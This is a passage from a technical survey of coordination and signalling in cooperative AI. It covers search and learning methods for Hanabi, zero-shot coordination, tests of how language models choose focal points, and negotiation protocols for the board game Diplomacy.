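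Learning to signal through self-play is hard for a different reason. A new signal has no value until another player understands it. If Italy tries one at random, Austria doesn't react, and Italy learns that the order was a waste. Bard and colleagues, who study Hanabi, argue that in reinforcement learning generally, changing one action at a time gives a misleading picture of a code, because the meaning of each signal depends on when the sender would have used the others.

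### Hanabi

Researchers have studied signalling by moves most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. They hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own.

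On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Hint: the player names a colour or a number and points out all of a teammate's cards that match it. This uses up one of the team's information tokens, of which it starts with eight.
- Discard: the player gives up a card, and the team gets a token back.
- Play: the player tries to add a card to a stack. If it doesn't fit, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Under the official rules, a team that loses all three scores nothing.

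Completing a stack also earns a token. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the number of every card it needs to play. Good teams therefore use hints to communicate more than their literal content.

Suppose a player has a red 1 that can be played now and a yellow 1 that can't. A teammate who says "your 1s are here" points at both cards. If the teammate says "this one is red" instead, the player doesn't know the card's number. But the teammate would have little reason to mention the card unless it was playable, so the player can infer that it is. Bard and colleagues report that people start reasoning this way in their first game.

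Experienced players go further with a move they call a finesse. Suppose the white 1 has been played, but no red cards have. Anna tells Carla that she has a 2. It is the red 2, but Carla will assume it is the white one and try to play it. Ben, who plays between them, can see Carla's card and knows this would fail. The best explanation for such a bad hint is that he is holding the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, and Carla can then play her red 2, so the players get two cards down for one hint token.

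The rules require every hint here to be literally true. Any further meaning depends on what the players think Anna would have done if she had seen different cards.

### Search with a known partner

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed how to search in Hanabi without losing track of such meanings. Its method, SPARTA, starts from a team policy that every player knows, called the blueprint. Gray and colleagues later used the same word for SearchBot's imitation policy.

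In the simplest version, only one player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint. The searcher keeps a list of all the hands they might be holding, with a probability for each. Whenever a partner acts, the searcher asks how likely the partner would have been to do that if the searcher held each hand. If $B(h)$ is the current probability of hand $h$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the partner would take action $a$ on seeing it, then the new probability is

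$$B'(h) = \frac{B(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} B(h')\,\pi(a \mid h')}$$

The searcher works out what a hint implies by ruling out any hand that would have led the partner, on seeing it, to act differently.

On their own turn, the searcher draws hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game many times for each legal action (about 20 actions with two players). All players, including the searcher, follow the blueprint in these simulations. The searcher then takes the action with the best average score if it beats the blueprint's choice by at least 0.05 points, and otherwise follows the blueprint.

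The searcher's partners don't need to know why the searcher departed from the blueprint. They react as the blueprint tells them to, and the searcher has already taken that reaction into account. Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't make the team worse on average, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows:

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \ge -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

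Here $T$ is the maximum number of turns, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulations per move. The bound is very loose. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, proved that a game of Hanabi can last up to 89 turns. With 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, the bound guarantees only that search lowers the score by no more than 890 points, when the maximum score is 25. The practical case for SPARTA therefore rests on its experimental results.

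### A hint that changes its meaning

Even if search by one player helps, it can go wrong when both players search independently, each assuming that the other follows the blueprint, as a small example shows.

Anna and Ben have one token left. Three of Ben's cards matter. The left card is a white 4, which would fit on the white stack now, and the other white 4 has already been discarded. The middle card is a useless green 1, and the right card is the red 5. Before Anna's turn, Ben thinks the left card is equally likely to be the white 4 or a useless white 1, and that there is a 10% chance the team needs the middle card.

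Their blueprint says:

1. If Ben's left card is playable, Anna hints its colour and Ben plays it.
2. Otherwise, if Ben's right card is a 5, Anna hints "5".
3. If Ben has no card to play, he discards the one on the right. If he knows that it is a 5, he discards the middle one instead.

Under the blueprint, Anna says "white" and Ben plays the 4. But her hint uses the last token, so Anna has to discard next, and Ben then throws away the red 5, which loses the team a point.

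If Anna searches, she notices this and says "5" first. Ben follows the blueprint and discards the green 1, which earns a token. Anna uses it to say "white", Ben plays the 4, and the red 5 is safe.

Suppose Ben searches too. When Anna says "5", he reasons that she would have said "white" if his left card had been playable, so it must be the useless white 1. Discarding it seems completely safe, while discarding the middle card carries a 10% risk. He discards the left card, which is actually the last white 4, and the team can no longer place the white 4 or the white 5.

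| Who searches | Anna's first hint | Ben's response | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | "white" | plays the white 4, later discards the red 5 | 1 |
| Anna | "5" | discards the green 1 | 0 |
| Both, separately | "5" | discards the white 4 | 2 |
| Both, with Ben repeating Anna's search | "5" | discards the green 1 | 0 |

Under the blueprint, Anna's hint means "your right card is a 5, and your left card isn't playable". Once she searches, it means only "your right card is a 5". Ben misreads the hint because he still uses the old meaning.

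Lerer and colleagues found the same problem in full games. With a handwritten program called SmartBot as the blueprint, two players averaged 22.99 points without search and 24.21 when one of them searched. When both searched separately and chose whatever looked best, they averaged only about 14. A player would sometimes see a move that the blueprint wouldn't make with any possible hand, which left no hands on the player's list, so Lerer and colleagues had to make the players less certain about each other. The players did better when they left the blueprint only for a large expected gain. They averaged 24.18 with a minimum gain of 0.2 points, but no setting beat having just one searcher.

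### Repeating the partner's search

The last row of the table shows the solution that Lerer and colleagues chose. Both players agree beforehand on the blueprint, the search procedure and the random seed. After Anna's hint, Ben repeats her search for every hand she might have been holding. He finds that she would have said "5" with either left card in view, so the hint tells him nothing about it. (SearchBot, by contrast, has to keep its seed secret.)

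This takes a lot of computation because a player may have up to ten million possible hands, so the players agree on a limit. Until they have worked through a partner's earlier search, they follow the blueprint. They can put that work off, since later hints often cut the list of hands to a manageable size. With a limit of 10,000 hands, they could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%. SmartBot's score rose from 24.21 to 24.48, a small gain that took roughly a thousand times as many simulations.

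*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reduces computation by no longer tracking every hand exactly. A neural network predicts a player's hidden cards from what has happened in the game, and the search draws likely hands from those predictions. This gave 55% to 91% of the benefit of exact search with 4.6 to 35.8 times less computation. The problem of changed meanings remained, with an average score of 24.48 when one player searched but 24.34 when two searched separately. The loss is much smaller than in the worst runs with SmartBot, perhaps because a learned estimate rarely rules out a hand completely.

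### Changing two moves at once

Even when the partners repeat each other's searches, SPARTA assumes that everyone will follow the blueprint after the current move. It therefore can't discover a new hint that would work only if the partner also responded in a new way. For example, if the blueprint doesn't include the finesse, Anna's hint makes Carla play the wrong card.

Checking all such combinations is infeasible. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, estimate that looking one move ahead for each of two players would mean comparing about $20^{20}$ joint policies, or roughly $10^{26}$. They instead train the policy a little more during the game. The program copies the blueprint network and simulates many games from the current situation, in which both players use the copy for their next moves and then return to the blueprint.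 After thousands of small adjustments to the copy, the program compares it with the original over 10,000 simulated games and uses the copy only if it is clearly better. Training adjusts both players' behaviour together, so a new hint and a new response can develop at the same time.

Both players must end up with the same new policy. The search uses only public information, such as past moves and the cards on the table, so each player could in principle run it alone and get the same result. In the experiments, Fickinger and colleagues ran it once and gave the result to both players. That is reasonable for testing the search, but it means the players received their new agreement from outside the game.

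Fickinger and colleagues also tested a harder version of Hanabi in which the team can have at most two tokens. Each result comes from 2,000 two-player games:

| Method | Average, eight tokens | Perfect games | Average, two tokens | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 24.23 | 63.2% | 22.99 | 17.5% |
| SPARTA, one player searches | 24.57 | 73.9% | 23.60 | 25.9% |
| SPARTA, both players search | 24.61 | 75.5% | 23.67 | 26.9% |
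| Fine-tuning, one player searches | 24.59 | 75.1% | 23.61 | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning, both players search | 24.62 | 75.9% | 23.76 | 31.0% |

In the normal game, the search methods' results are too close to tell apart. With two hint tokens, joint fine-tuning produced perfect games 31.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for joint SPARTA. That difference is almost three standard errors, so changing both players' moves at once seems to help when hints are scarce. However, joint fine-tuning takes 180 seconds per move, while the simplest version of SPARTA takes four.

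### Where Hanabi stands now

Self-play in Hanabi approached its ceiling quickly. The best learning program that Bard and colleagues trained in 2019 averaged 22.73 with two players. By the end of that year, SPARTA had reached 24.61, and fine-tuning added 0.01 in 2021. Some deals make a perfect score impossible, so there isn't much left to gain. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on the best human players, but experienced players guessed that the best might get perfect scores 60% to 70% of the time when trying for them.

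With more than two players, the best results come from a program that hardly uses the literal meaning of hints. It numbers the possible instructions to each teammate, adds the numbers up, starting again from zero when the total gets too large, and gives the hint that stands for the result. Each teammate can see everyone else's cards, so they can work out the other instructions and subtract them to find their own. The code is extremely efficient, but it only works with teammates who have learned it. In the summary by Grooten and colleagues, this program combined with SPARTA averaged 24.83 with three players, 24.96 with four and 24.94 with five.

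General-purpose language models don't come with an agreed code, and they score lower. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them, each teamed with copies of itself. The best, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced people at about 18 to 23 points and the best search programs above 23. The study's scoring was generous, because a team that lost its last life kept its points.

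One of their experiments suggests that the models weren't making full use of the information they had. They ran Grok-3-mini ten times on the same five-player deal. When they removed the list of what each card could be from the prompt, its average score rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4. When they restored the list and told it to calculate probabilities before choosing, it averaged 16.1. These are small differences on a single deal. The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

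### What doesn't carry over to Diplomacy

The main obstacle to using SPARTA in Diplomacy is that players don't know each other's policies. The method assumes they know them perfectly, which Lerer and colleagues consider reasonable for robots in one factory or cars from one company. A Diplomacy player has six opponents with different habits. If Austria's model of Italy is wrong, Austria will make the same mistake as Ben and may rule out the truth. Austria can't repeat Italy's search either, because it doesn't know what procedure Italy uses, or whether Italy uses one at all.

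Jacob and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding piKL's pull toward human play to SPARTA, with an imitation policy as the blueprint. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as imitation alone and scored much higher when playing with copies of itself. Staying close to human play limits how far the meaning of a move can drift from what a human partner would expect, but the method still depends on a good model of the partner.

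Players also signal about different things in the two games. A hint in Hanabi concerns cards, which Anna can't change by deciding to, and the possible hands form a definite list, even if it has ten million entries. In no-press Diplomacy, the units are all in plain view, and Austria wants to know what Italy will do next. Italy can change its mind after sending the signal, or may never have meant it, so an Austrian player who understands the supports perfectly still has to decide whether to trust them. Hanabi players share one score and gain nothing by misleading each other, while Diplodocus gained a great deal when Zijlstra believed it was friendly.

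Rivals can read these signals too. When Italy supports an Austrian army, Turkey also sees that the two may be forming an alliance. In the earlier example, the unneeded support gained Italy 0.016 by making Austria more cooperative. Suppose it also makes Turkey 20 percentage points more likely to join France in an attack that would lose Italy 0.10. The expected loss is then 0.02, so Italy would do better not to signal. Likewise, an Italian army that moves from Tyrolia to Piedmont reassures Austria, but France may take the move as a threat because Piedmont borders Marseilles.

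Contract bridge is closer to this situation. Two partners tell each other about their hidden cards through their bids, and the opposing pair hears every bid. *Learned Belief Search* mentions 2020 work by Tian and colleagues that applied joint search to bridge bidding, where a new bid is useless unless the partner also learns how to answer it. But bridge partners stay together for the whole game and can agree beforehand on what their bids mean. In Diplomacy, six other players see Italy's moves, and any of them might be an ally one year and an enemy the next.

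## Reaching agreement with unknown partners

Unlike bridge partners, two strangers in an anonymous no-press game can't agree on conventions beforehand, and neither can two programs from different companies. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning method several teams should all use if their agents will have to work together in games nobody has specified yet and the teams can't discuss any particular game beforehand.

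Zero-shot coordination means coordinating well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. The agents learn separately, and their policies stay fixed once they meet. Researchers measure success by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, whereas self-play pairs agents that trained together. The two DORA agents that did badly in each other's games had in effect failed a cross-play test.

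Adapting to a partner is a different skill, in which the agent can study its partner, a person or any kind of program, during play. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, an agent in the cooking game Overcooked guesses which type of partner it has and switches to a suitable response. Over several games, players can correct earlier misunderstandings. A zero-shot agent can't do this, but it can assume that its partner has also prepared to play with a stranger.

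### Focal points

People can sometimes match a stranger's choice without preparation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed problems such as where to meet a friend after the two of you get separated in New York. An answer that stands out to both people is called a focal point.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if their numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, so random choices succeed 1% of the time. People do better because they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

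Payoffs can't explain why players favour 1 over 37, because the prize is the same for every number and shuffling the numbers would leave the payoff table unchanged. The preference has to come from the labels and from what the players expect each other to notice.

Aharon and colleagues use four features to describe what makes an option stand out. It may be the only one with some property or the only one without it, or it may lie at the centre or at an extreme. But more than one option often stands out, and a focal point works only if both players find the same one most obvious. For example, a player who looks for an extreme could choose 1 while the other chooses 100.

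### Other-play and the lever game

Other-play is for players who have no shared labels. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. The nine levers have no names or positions that two strangers could use to tell them apart.

A pair of agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. Another pair will do the same, but which lever they settle on depends on chance. If one agent from each pair meet, they match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is

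$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 1 \approx 0.11$$

If both had learned to choose the odd lever, they would get 0.9, about eight times as much, so it is the best lever for strangers even though ordinary self-play rejects it.

Mixing the two choices doesn't help. If each agent chooses the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise one of the nine, the expected payoff is

$$0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

This is highest at $p=1$. A player doesn't need much confidence that the partner will choose the odd lever. If the partner chooses it with probability $q$, choosing it too earns $0.9q$, while any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$, so the odd lever is better when $q$ is above about 11%.

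To apply this to other games, Hu and colleagues use symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game's positions and actions that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. Other-play looks for the policy that does best when the partner uses the same policy under a random relabelling:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

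Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $J$ is the team's expected score. In training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so it can't rely on particular labels. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can't do better with another method.

In Hanabi, swapping the five colours doesn't change the game. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a self-play method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play average to 15.32. Adding a task in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable raised it slightly more, to 17.65, and combining the two raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed around 24 throughout, so these differences were visible only in cross-play.

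Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, under rules that let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had done much better in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. *The Convention Gap* (2026), which reviews studies of people playing Hanabi with AI, likewise reports that programs' scores with each other need not predict how well they cooperate with people.

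Other-play doesn't prevent every private convention. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours doesn't affect this code. Several policies can also be equally good under other-play but incompatible with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-stage lever game and adds a tie-breaking rule.

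### Off-belief learning

A hint in Hanabi is always literally true, but anything else it conveys depends on a convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train agents to start from what is certain and add further meanings in a controlled way:

1. Start with a policy that chooses actions at random. A random player's hints are still true, but the choice of hint reveals nothing else.
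2. In each situation, work out what the hidden cards might be as if everyone's past moves had come from that random policy.
3. Choose the best action on the assumption that everyone will use the new policy from now on. They will also interpret moves as if a random player had made them.
4. Continue until the new policy settles down. This is level 1.
5. For level 2, repeat the process with level 1 in place of the random policy, and so on.

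A small game illustrates the distinction between past and future. Alice can see whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, but Bob can't. She can end the game to gain 1 point, send a signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. If the game continues, Bob can end it to gain 0.5 points or guess the animal. The pair gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

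Agents trained by self-play learn to use the light and score 10. But "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents from different runs score 10 together if their codes match and −10 if they don't.

Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he stops for 0.5. Alice can predict this, so she compares 0.5 for using the light, 1 for ending the game, and $-5+10=5$ for removing the wall. She removes the wall, and agents from separate runs reliably score 5.

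Training against a random partner wouldn't have worked. Alice would expect Bob to act at random even after seeing the animal, so she would see no reason to give up points to remove the wall and would end the game for 1 point.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for games in which players take turns, each starting policy leads to only one result once the amount of randomness in the agents' choices is fixed. Separate runs should therefore agree, and in two-player Hanabi they nearly did:

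| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, players can get almost 21 points without any conventions. Higher levels recover most of the points that conventions add, and agents from separate runs still agree. But even level 4 agents score about seven points less with the imitation of human play than in cross-play. Some of this gap comes from the imitation's mistakes, and the rest probably comes from human conventions that the agents had no way to learn.

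### Learning from human Hanabi games

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues started instead from about 240,000 two-player games on the website BoardGameArena. A network trained to imitate the players predicted 63.6% of human moves. The usual next step is to train a best response to this network, but that has the same weakness as BRBot in Diplomacy.

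The program piKL3 uses piKL's pull toward human play at three stages. It first builds a better model of people by combining search with pulls of different strengths, which produces simulated players who range from average to excellent. It then learns to be a good partner for these players, with a weak pull toward the original imitation model. During actual games, it searches again but stays close to what it has learned unless another action looks much better. This search is meant to catch serious mistakes when a person leads the game into an unfamiliar position.

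In the main test, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a plain best response to the imitation model. They couldn't chat and didn't know who their partner was. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
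| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The total also includes two newcomers. On average, both programs were better partners for strangers than the human experts were, but piKL3's lead over the experts is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of games as independent, and its lead over the other program is negligible. The human experts averaged 23.14 with each other but 9.12 with beginners, who averaged about 14.5 with either program. Much of an expert's skill seems to depend on having a partner who knows the same conventions.

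In another experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and got perfect scores in 31.9% and 22.5% of games. Neither difference reaches the usual standard of statistical significance ($p$ = 0.097 and 0.058). The experts knew which program they were playing with and had time to learn how it played, so the experiment tested cooperation over repeated games rather than zero-shot coordination.

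Human data seems to make a large difference. Hu and colleagues note that methods without it score about 16 when paired with a similar imitation of human play, while piKL3 and the plain best response score about 23 when paired with the models they trained with. Training with those models gave piKL3 and the best response an unfair advantage, but that alone is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap.

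How well a program plays with people also depends on whose games it learned from. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts did worse with their programs partly because serious players tend to use other sites. On one such site, hanab.live, many players follow a shared set of techniques called the H-group conventions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used 147,621 games from that site to train human-like test partners. They released only 3,079 of the games, so contestants have to learn the community's habits from a small sample. Each contestant's program then plays 1,000 games with test partners that it can't inspect.

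Other researchers are still trying to train agents without human games. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that the common approach of training with many different partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. They create variations of a game by blocking some of its states, and report good results with human partners. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to focus their visual attention on the same prominent objects, which resembles teaching them to use focal points.

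### Do language models find the same focal points?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might notice the same things as people without any special training. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and full agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

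When told to coordinate, people scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50, and Alibaba's Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. But the model scores compare models only with others from the same family. Aharon and colleagues also pooled different families, which is more relevant to unknown partners, and found that people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

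The models and people answered some questions differently. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly picked Florida. The models tended to pick whichever option came first, but when told to choose the most distinctive one, they nearly always picked Ontario, the only place outside the United States. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Ontario and 1979 are good focal points for players who all reason this way.

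Telling the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham raised the pooled score to the human level or above, but that helps only if you know where your partner comes from. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B sometimes produced long explanations and then just chose the first option in a shuffled list.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with conflicting interests. Two players on a board decide separately who should get each of several discs. If they agree, the chosen player gains the disc's value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. Paired with choices that students had made earlier, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and the students 32.0. The model behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player. Telling it to maximise its own score lowered its average to 27.3, while telling it to cooperate raised it to 29.1. A player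 who claims more than the other will concede does worse, as in Munich.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine small games, including the cat and dog game. In one test, five models wrote programs that could play both Alice and Bob. Each program averaged 9.75 with itself, but programs by different models averaged −0.51 together, when they could have scored 5 by removing the wall. Separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro always agreed with one another but averaged −1.63 with those of other models. When the models played directly, Gemini took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each explained why its reading was the natural one.

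More capable models weren't always better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 because it became more likely to assume a convention that its partner didn't share.

Labels can also disrupt coordination when payoffs alone would have been enough to guide it. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, while a different lever had a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, but all six written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow.

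Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers give their models the same short set of written principles. The first version tells a model not to rely on a signal or a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With these principles, every pairing of four models scored exactly 5 in the cat-and-dog game, though each pairing played only five games. The principles can also make models too cautious. In a similar ten-round game, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points by working out a code during play. With the principles, they chose the safe option every time and scored 50.

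### What carries over to Diplomacy

Hu and colleagues tested other-play and off-belief learning on small games and Hanabi, where all players share one score. Diplomacy is harder for both methods.

Other-play depends on symmetries, and the standard Diplomacy map has few, if any. You can't swap Russia with England, for instance, because Russia starts with an extra unit. If the map has no symmetries, other-play is the same as ordinary self-play and would not have helped the two DORAs agree. A designer could treat roughly similar positions as symmetric, but another designer might ignore different details.

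The same irregularity gives players many possible focal points. They might leave a disputed centre to the nearest power, as in the game with the discs. A power with 16 centres is an obvious common enemy, so the others know whom to work with and whom to attack. Most disputes are less clear, and different tie-breakers can favour different players, as in Munich.

Hu and colleagues point out that their method, off-belief learning, is not guaranteed to produce a single result when players move at the same time, as they do in Diplomacy. They suggest putting the players in a fixed order for the calculation and having the later player assume that the earlier one moved at random.

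We can try this on the matching game, using each player's own payoffs. If Austria goes first in the calculation and Italy assumes that Austria attacks half the time, Italy expects 1.5 from attacking and 0.5 from supporting, so it attacks. Austria predicts this and supports, and Italy takes Munich. If Italy goes first, Austria takes Munich. Both programs therefore have to use the same order, and that order determines who gets Munich. If a successful attack were worth the same to each player whoever made it, even a fixed order wouldn't help, because the later player would have no reason to prefer either choice.

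Both methods also try to maximise a team's score. In Diplomacy the total score across all players is fixed, so the players have to form a team before there is a team score to maximise. Choosing the team is itself a coordination problem. Suppose Austria wants to ally with Italy, Italy with France, and France with Austria. All three are willing to cooperate, but no two have chosen each other. If each picked one of the other two at random, a player's chance of being picked in return would be one in two. With all six other powers to choose from, it would be one in six.

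Although it depends on familiar habits, human-anchored play has the best record in Diplomacy so far. Diplodocus learned from human games which alliances people usually form and which orders they give, so it didn't have to work out either from the rules.

A Diplomacy game also lasts long enough for strangers to learn about each other, but the strict definition of zero-shot coordination excludes such learning. Suppose Austria and Italy each attack Munich or support the other's attack with equal probability until one attacks and the other supports, and then keep those roles. They have a 7 in 8 chance of coordinating within three turns. But Germany can also see the failed attempts, and three turns may be enough for it to bring up another army.

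## Agreements: searching over contracts

Austria and Italy wouldn't need several turns of trial and error over Munich if they could exchange proposals first. Restricted press lets them do that, and a program can take part without understanding English. The program still has to decide which agreements to offer, accept and keep.

### Earlier negotiating programs

Programmers have been writing negotiators for Diplomacy since the 1980s. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) summarises three of them. The Israeli Diplomat imitated a wartime government, with a "Prime Minister" module that dealt with the other players and passed their suggestions to other modules for advice. Diplomat treated negotiation as trade and ran simulated auctions to decide who got a deal. Diplominator worked like a bank, in that it estimated how likely each player was to return a favour and stopped helping players who owed it too much.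 According to Tan, Diplomat did worse than DumbBot, which doesn't negotiate.

Tan wrote Agent Madoff for the Diplomacy league of a 2017 contest between negotiating programs. All the entrants used the same module to choose their moves, so they differed only in how they negotiated. They could promise to give a particular order or to stay out of certain provinces, and the software enforced these promises.

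Agent Madoff accepts or rejects proposals using handwritten formulas. If another player asks it to support an attack on an occupied province, its probability of accepting is

$$0.2f_s + 0.1(1-p_s) + 0.5(1-n) + 0.1p_t + 0.1f_t$$

Here $f_s$ and $p_s$ measure how friendly and how strong the player asking for support is, $f_t$ and $p_t$ do the same for the target, and $n$ measures how much Agent Madoff needs the unit for something else. All of them run from 0 to 1. Suppose Agent Madoff plays Italy, and Austria asks for support into Munich. Nobody has helped or attacked Italy so far, and Austria and Germany have six centres each. If the Italian army was only going to hold, the probability is 0.5. If it was going to attack Munich itself, $n$ equals the program's fixed rating of Munich, and with a rating of 0.9 the probability drops to 0.3. So a clash of plans makes the program less likely to agree,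 though that is when the two players most need an agreement. (The formula also makes Agent Madoff more willing to attack players who have been friendly to it, which is probably a mistake.)

De Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* that no entrant in the 2017 or 2018 contest did significantly better than a program that never negotiated. Their experiments also showed that coalitions matter in the game, so the entrants had something to gain from negotiating.

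### Contracts

Kramár and colleagues started from programs that Anthony and colleagues had trained for no-press play, and added negotiation without any further training. In their system, a contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair of restrictions:

$$D = (R_i, R_j), \qquad R_i \subseteq A_i, \quad R_j \subseteq A_j$$

$A_i$ is the set of player $i$'s legal actions this turn, and $R_i$ is the subset the contract allows. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), one player promises to move from Piedmont to Marseilles and not to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, and the other promises to move from Brest to Gascony. Both can do what they like with their remaining units.

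This definition makes contracts easy to simulate. To predict a player who has signed one, the program takes that player's usual policy, removes the forbidden actions and scales up the others:

$$\pi_i^{R_i}(a) = \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(a')} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i$$

Suppose Italy would normally attack Munich 60% of the time, hold 30% and support an Austrian attack 10%. If a contract rules out the Italian attack, the program raises its estimates to 75% for holding and 25% for supporting Austria.

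A contract could restrict a player to any set of actions. Kramár and colleagues tested two types, each with its own protocol, or rules for reaching an agreement. Both types apply to two players and last only for the coming turn.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players can make only one contract, peace. A player at peace with Austria may not move into a province that an Austrian unit occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that Austria owns, or help anyone else do so. Each player tells each of the others whether they want peace, and the contract takes effect between two players if both want it. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

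Peace would free the Austrian army in Trieste and the Italian army in Venice to go elsewhere. It wouldn't help with the attack on Munich, because both armies could still attack a German city. Peace contracts therefore help players commit, but they don't help two allies match their orders.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, each player offers each of the others one contract that spells out every order both of them would give. With seven negotiators, there are 42 proposals, and each player is involved in 12 of them. Each player then chooses one of those 12, and a contract takes effect only if both its parties choose it. At most three pairs can reach a deal on any turn, so at least one player is always left out. This gives players a reason to make fair offers, since a partner who gets a poor one can choose somebody else's.

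### How the programs decide what to offer

For peace contracts, the program simulates the coming turn with and without the agreement. It samples joint actions from the players' usual policies, computes the resulting positions, and averages its own estimated score over them. For the version with peace, it keeps the same joint actions but resamples any action by either partner that would break the contract. If its average score is higher with peace, it proposes peace. Reusing the samples reduces noise because the two averages then differ only through the actions that were resampled.

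With full contracts, the program can't check every possibility. If each partner has $10^{20}$ possible actions, there are $10^{40}$ contracts between them. Instead, a program playing Italy would prepare its offer to Austria like this:

1. It draws many actions for each country from their usual policies and keeps the most promising ones.
2. It pairs each remaining Italian action with each remaining Austrian one. Each pair is a possible contract.
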